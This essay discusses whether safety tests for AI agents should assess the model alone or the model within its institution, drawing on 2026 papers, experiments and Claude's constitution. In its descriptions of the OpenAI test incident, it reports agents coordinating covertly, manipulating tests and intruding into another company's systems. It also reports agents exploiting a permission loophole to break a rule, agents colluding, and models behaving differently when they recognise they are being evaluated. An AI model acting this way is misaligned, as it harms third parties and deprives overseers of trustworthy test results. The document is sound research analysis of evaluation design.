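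Retraining can make an institution's effects part of the model's disposition. Moving the marketplace agent to a site without records does not by itself change its disposition, but suppose its owner retrains it every month on the jobs that earned the most. On the new site, those will tend to be the jobs where it offered its partners less. After a few months, low offers may have become part of its disposition, and it may keep making them if it returns to the first marketplace. A crossed experiment would then attribute the low offers to the model, although the site without records had produced them. People can pick up habits from an institution in much the same way.

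The same is true of developers' own training. Piche and colleagues trained greedy and generous agents from the same model on the same game, changing the rule about whose points counted. That rule was part of the training regime, but its effects on the agents' behaviour persisted when they met new partners.

The selection test in *CoopEval* made successful models more common but did not change the models themselves, so an experimenter could still test each one under any regime. After retraining, an experimenter can test the original model only if someone has kept its weights. A company that has kept them can run the old and new versions under the same rules, with the same partners and no memories of earlier jobs. Any consistent difference between the two must then come from the retraining.

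## Should safety tests assess the model alone or the model within its institution?

Running an old and a new version of an agent under the same rules can isolate the effect of retraining, but the result may not hold under other rules. Designers of safety tests have to decide how much of the agent's surroundings to include.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, and each was supposed to work in isolation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how they found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and organised efforts to manipulate the tests. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to get information about how the tests worked. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed this coordination.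 But agents with a different disposition might have ignored the channel or reported it.

### The case for testing institutions

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes evaluating the "model-in-institution". Agents that each behave well alone can still use up a shared resource or punish one another until everyone is worse off. The paper therefore recommends that tests vary the group, the resource, the enforcement and the means of repairing cooperation, as well as the model.

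Researchers at Anthropic built a simulated consultancy and a software team from agents with different roles, and gave the consultancy business problems based on real enforcement actions by US agencies. The results suggest that organisations of well-behaved agents may trade ethics for business success in ways that single agents do not. However, the agents' prompts contributed more to the misconduct than the organisation's structure did. Each owner writes their own prompts, so the prompts are part of neither the model nor the marketplace, and evaluators who ignore them could misidentify the cause of misconduct.

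Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious case in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, the theoretical companion to the Cournot experiment. They expect capable models to develop goals their developers did not intend, and to override their training when it conflicts with those goals. Good behaviour should therefore be in an agent's interest whatever its goals are. They borrow a grammar of rules from the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, in which a complete rule states who must do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they don't (the "or else"). They argue that training can teach an agent every part of such a rule except the "or else", which has to come from outside the agent.

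They also argue that institutions are easier to check. Two agents that behave well separately may collude when they meet, so a tester would have to examine every pair, and a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. An institution's rules need checking only once, however many agents join. After that, someone has to monitor the thousand agents rather than every pair.

This comparison is too favourable to institutions. If the thousand agents run on five models, there are only 15 pairings of models to test, including each model with itself, although agents on the same model can still differ in their prompts and memories. Checking the rules also requires knowing something about the agents, because a penalty deters an agent only if it outweighs what the agent gains by breaking the rule. That gain depends on the agent's goals, which Pierucci and colleagues think developers cannot control. In the simulated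 town, for example, Anchor had been instructed to produce conflict and treated being reported as more of it.

Pierucci and colleagues rely on penalties alone because they doubt that AI agents have anything like the conscience that helps sustain human institutions. The doubt is reasonable, but Abdullah X's *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) found that four models never tried to break a detailed written rule that was not enforced.

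### The case for testing the model

Anthropic trains general values and prefers judgement to rules in most cases, because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation" (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, and it keeps absolute rules against a few extreme actions, such as helping to make biological weapons. It also raises the concern that training a model on a narrow rule can change its values more broadly. For example, a model that has to recommend professional help even when this does not serve the user may learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people.

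Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) give the argument a mathematical form in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. In their example, two firms' agents develop software together. A contract can penalise an agent that contributes nothing, but if nobody can verify how hard each agent worked, self-interested agents will do less than would be best for both firms. More generally, a contract may have to treat several situations alike because nobody can efficiently tell them apart, even though the best action differs between them. Huang and colleagues prove that self-interested agents then fall short of the best total outcome on average, whatever fines or bonuses the contract contains.

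The proof assumes much of what it concludes. Its main condition is that every available contract leaves some situations in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails if a contract can cover every relevant situation or attach unlimited payments to the right result. They consider such contracts unrealistic, so their argument depends on how often real contracts leave important gaps.

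Agents that care about one another can cooperate where selfish agents would defect. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose also that an agent values each of its partner's points at w of its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates when w is above two-thirds. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent cooperates when w is above one quarter. An agent generous enough to cooperate with a cooperator will therefore also cooperate with someone who always defects, and score nothing.

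For this reason, Huang and colleagues call for ways to certify that an agent is cooperative, so that its partners can rely on it and it can avoid being exploited. Certification is an institution, so their case for better dispositions depends on one too. This makes the two positions closer than the papers' titles suggest. Huang and two coauthors, Truong and Jin, also worked on the workshop paper that calls for institutional design.

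Some experimental evidence supports starting with the model. In Huang and colleagues' simulations of a shared resource, agents that gave weight to others' welfare did better than selfish ones under every kind of contract tested. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that a single aligned agent could spread cooperation to untrained agents just by talking to them.

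Tewolde points out that such training helps only when developers and users choose to deploy the trained model. An owner whose generous agent keeps losing money may replace it. The training may also carry over poorly to new settings, so testers cannot assume that a model has the values its developer intended.

### Drivers and traffic lights

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare training a model to training drivers, and the systems around it to traffic lights and roundabouts. Roads need both, and the paper proposes shared systems that would link an agent's actions to a person or company, help agents make binding commitments, and let people report or undo harm. Such systems could also reward good training. For example, certificates could show which agents have certain safeguards so that other agents can avoid those without them, much as a browser warns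 people about an insecure website.

The right mixture depends on the kind of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict between agents with different goals, and treats collusion as a further risk. Two delivery robots that keep blocking each other in a corridor need a convention about who goes first, and kinder values might only make both wait. Greater loyalty between agents could make collusion worse.

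Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn from testing one agent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that nobody can predict dynamics such as collusion and cascading failures from single-agent tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes finding out which properties of agents cause good outcomes in groups, then testing agents for those properties. If that programme succeeds, single-agent tests will become more useful, but researchers will first need to run many group experiments to identify the properties.

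### Agents with different owners

A company can set rules for its own agents, but not for the other companies' agents they meet in a marketplace. Chan and colleagues expect shared systems to be harder to introduce between organisations than within one. They note that a way to undo an agent's mistakes is useful even if only one company adopts it, but an identity document for agents is useful only if others recognise it.

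Penalties also need a target that lasts. An owner can copy or replace an agent, so Törnberg argues that accountability has to rest on the people or organisations that operate it. Finding them may be difficult. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a distinctive phrase or idea, called a canary, in text that a suspicious agent reads, so that the company supplying the model can search for it and identify the account running the agent. This works only if the company cooperates.

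One advantage of training is that a model keeps its dispositions in every marketplace. But a developer can train only its own models, and its customers will still encounter models from other developers.

### Failed and captured institutions

People can neglect or exploit an institution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that established methods such as monitoring could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, and calls for research into why organisations do not apply them. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that institutions for agents bring familiar problems, including fake identities, manipulated reputations and regulators who serve the firms they regulate.

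Törnberg's example of capture is a scientific journal run by AI agents, whose editors might favour papers from particular operators. Törnberg recommends recording editors' decisions and allowing independent appeals, but admits that appeals may repeat the original bias and that promoting editors for past performance can concentrate power. Even an institution that avoids capture may stop working because, according to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), incentives erode as participants adapt to them. A good test result for a model within its institution therefore holds only for a limited time, even if nobody changes the model or the rules.

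A well-trained agent might refuse to serve a captured institution. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. But an agent may misjudge who is legitimate, because it often sees only part of a situation and people may be deceiving it. They therefore prefer that Claude raise concerns or decline a task rather than take more drastic action.

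Anyone who relies on the model must also trust the company that trains it. That company is an institution too, and a mistake or abuse in its training could affect every copy of the model. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* adds that the constitution hardly considers communication between agents. The constitution does tell Claude to be courteous to other agents and wary of hostile ones, but the agents in the OpenAI incident were too cooperative with each other.

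### What a clean record can hide

An agent may have a good record only because strong enforcement leaves it no alternative. In Abdullah X's experiment, an agent had to get work done on a confidential file. An outside specialist often offered a higher payoff than the company's own staff, but the file could not leave the company without approval or an authorised removal of sensitive material. The four models each played 96 episodes under every regime. These are the combined results for three of the regimes:

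| Regime | Episodes with a forbidden attempt | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed written rule, no enforcement | 0 of 384 | 0 of 384 |
| Program that checked the file's original permission | 51 of 384 | 0 of 384 |
| Program that checked the file's current permission | 46 of 384 | 22 of 384 |

Counting only violations makes the agents in the first two regimes look equally obedient, because it leaves out the 51 episodes in which the program blocked forbidden attempts. Many of those attempts would presumably have succeeded with the program switched off. The clean record under the written rule is better evidence about the models, but only about how they respond to that text. A shorter version of the rule led to 27 violations. With no rule there were 46, but nobody had told those agents that sending the file was forbidden, so they were not disobeying.

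In the third regime, an agent could sometimes make its current permission less strict by relabelling the file. Violations occurred in under 6% of episodes overall, but DeepSeek V3.2 broke the rule in 18 of the 24 episodes (75%) where this loophole was available to it. Two of the other models never did.

### A test for one agent

The owner of the marketplace agent could learn more by keeping the model, prompt and job the same while changing the regime. The test might begin with fines for cheating, public records and fair partners. Testers would then remove the fines, hide the records or bring in partners who cheat, one at a time, so that they know what caused any difference. They should count harm to customers as well as to partners, or they will mistake collusion for success.

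Testers need to choose the model's partners carefully. Perrault and Wilder point out that an agent may help a copy of itself because it cares about the group or because the copy shares its goals. Both motives produce the same behaviour until the two agents' interests conflict, so the test needs some jobs that create such a conflict.

Tests that change one feature at a time can miss the worst combination of features. The next table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of jobs on which two agents treat everyone fairly.

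| Regime | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, public records, fair partners | 90 | 99 |
| Fines removed | 89 | 98 |
| Records hidden | 88 | 97 |
| Partners who cheat | 87 | 98 |
| Fines removed and records hidden | 86 | 48 |
| Average | 88 | 88 |
| Worst case | 86 | 48 |

Agent B is fair as long as either fines or records could catch it. Testers who stopped after the fourth row would have preferred it, because it averaged 98% and Agent A averaged 88.5%. Those who reported only the average over all five rows would have called the agents equal. An owner needs the whole response profile, because the better choice depends on where the agent will work. If the first four regimes are equally common and fewer than a fifth of jobs have neither fines nor records, Agent B will treat people fairly more often. Agent A is still safer if one act of cheating could do great damage.

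Some of the regimes used in testing should be kept secret from the developer until development is over, or the developer may tune the agent to the test. The *Singapore Consensus* describes an arrangement that would help, in which outsiders test the model without access to its internals and the developer cannot see which tests they run.

In some runs, testers should also withdraw enforcement halfway through, telling only some of the agents, and compare these runs with ones that never had enforcement. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) reports an early precedent in which simple learning agents kept cooperating in certain games after researchers switched off the program that set their incentives. Those agents learned as they played, whereas a language model could retain the effects of enforcement only through its notes or its record of earlier rounds.

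Each regime needs many runs. An agent that cheats on 14% of jobs will still get through 20 independent jobs without cheating about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 jobs without cheating. The worst rate observed across regimes can also be too high by chance. If an agent cheats on 10% of jobs under all five regimes and testers observe 20 jobs under each, there is about an even chance that at least one regime will show a rate of 20% or more. Testers should therefore repeat the worst regime with new jobs before reporting its rate.

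Perrault and Wilder's experiment comes closest to this design. It varied the partner and the visibility of choices, but it had no penalties to withdraw. Törnberg proposes complementary experiments that put matched populations of agents under different rules. These would help someone choose the rules for a marketplace, but an owner wants to know what one agent will do under rules that other people have chosen.

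### When the model notices the test

Researchers can pay people real money in laboratory games but cannot pay a model. Perrault and Wilder describe two substitutes: asking the model to act as if it wanted imaginary credits, or training it to want them. They say it is an open question which substitute better predicts behaviour elsewhere.

Models may also behave differently because they know that someone is testing them. Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe models that recognise tests. Perrault and Wilder measured how often three models referred to the possibility of an evaluation or simulation in their reasoning or stated reasons:

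| Model | Private choices | Public choices | Told it was an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

These percentages are minimums. Even when the prompt said that it was an evaluation, no model mentioned this in more than half of its answers. GPT Sol mentioned being evaluated in only 4 of 400 responses across all settings, yet it became much less cooperative when told it was being evaluated. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the researchers could read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries of the other two models' reasoning.

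Being observed is therefore another regime that testers can vary, by making some tests obvious and disguising others as ordinary work. If an agent behaves much better in the obvious tests, its results there are poor evidence of how it will behave in the marketplace. If it behaves the same in both, it may be consistent, or it may have recognised the disguised tests as tests. Askell and colleagues want Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, but checking this requires another test, which Claude may also recognise.

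Perrault and Wilder warn against dismissing behaviour in tests as unreal, because models constantly infer what people expect of them and will do so in real work too. Records of real jobs can show whether an agent behaves at work as it did in tests, but only under the regimes it has already worked in.
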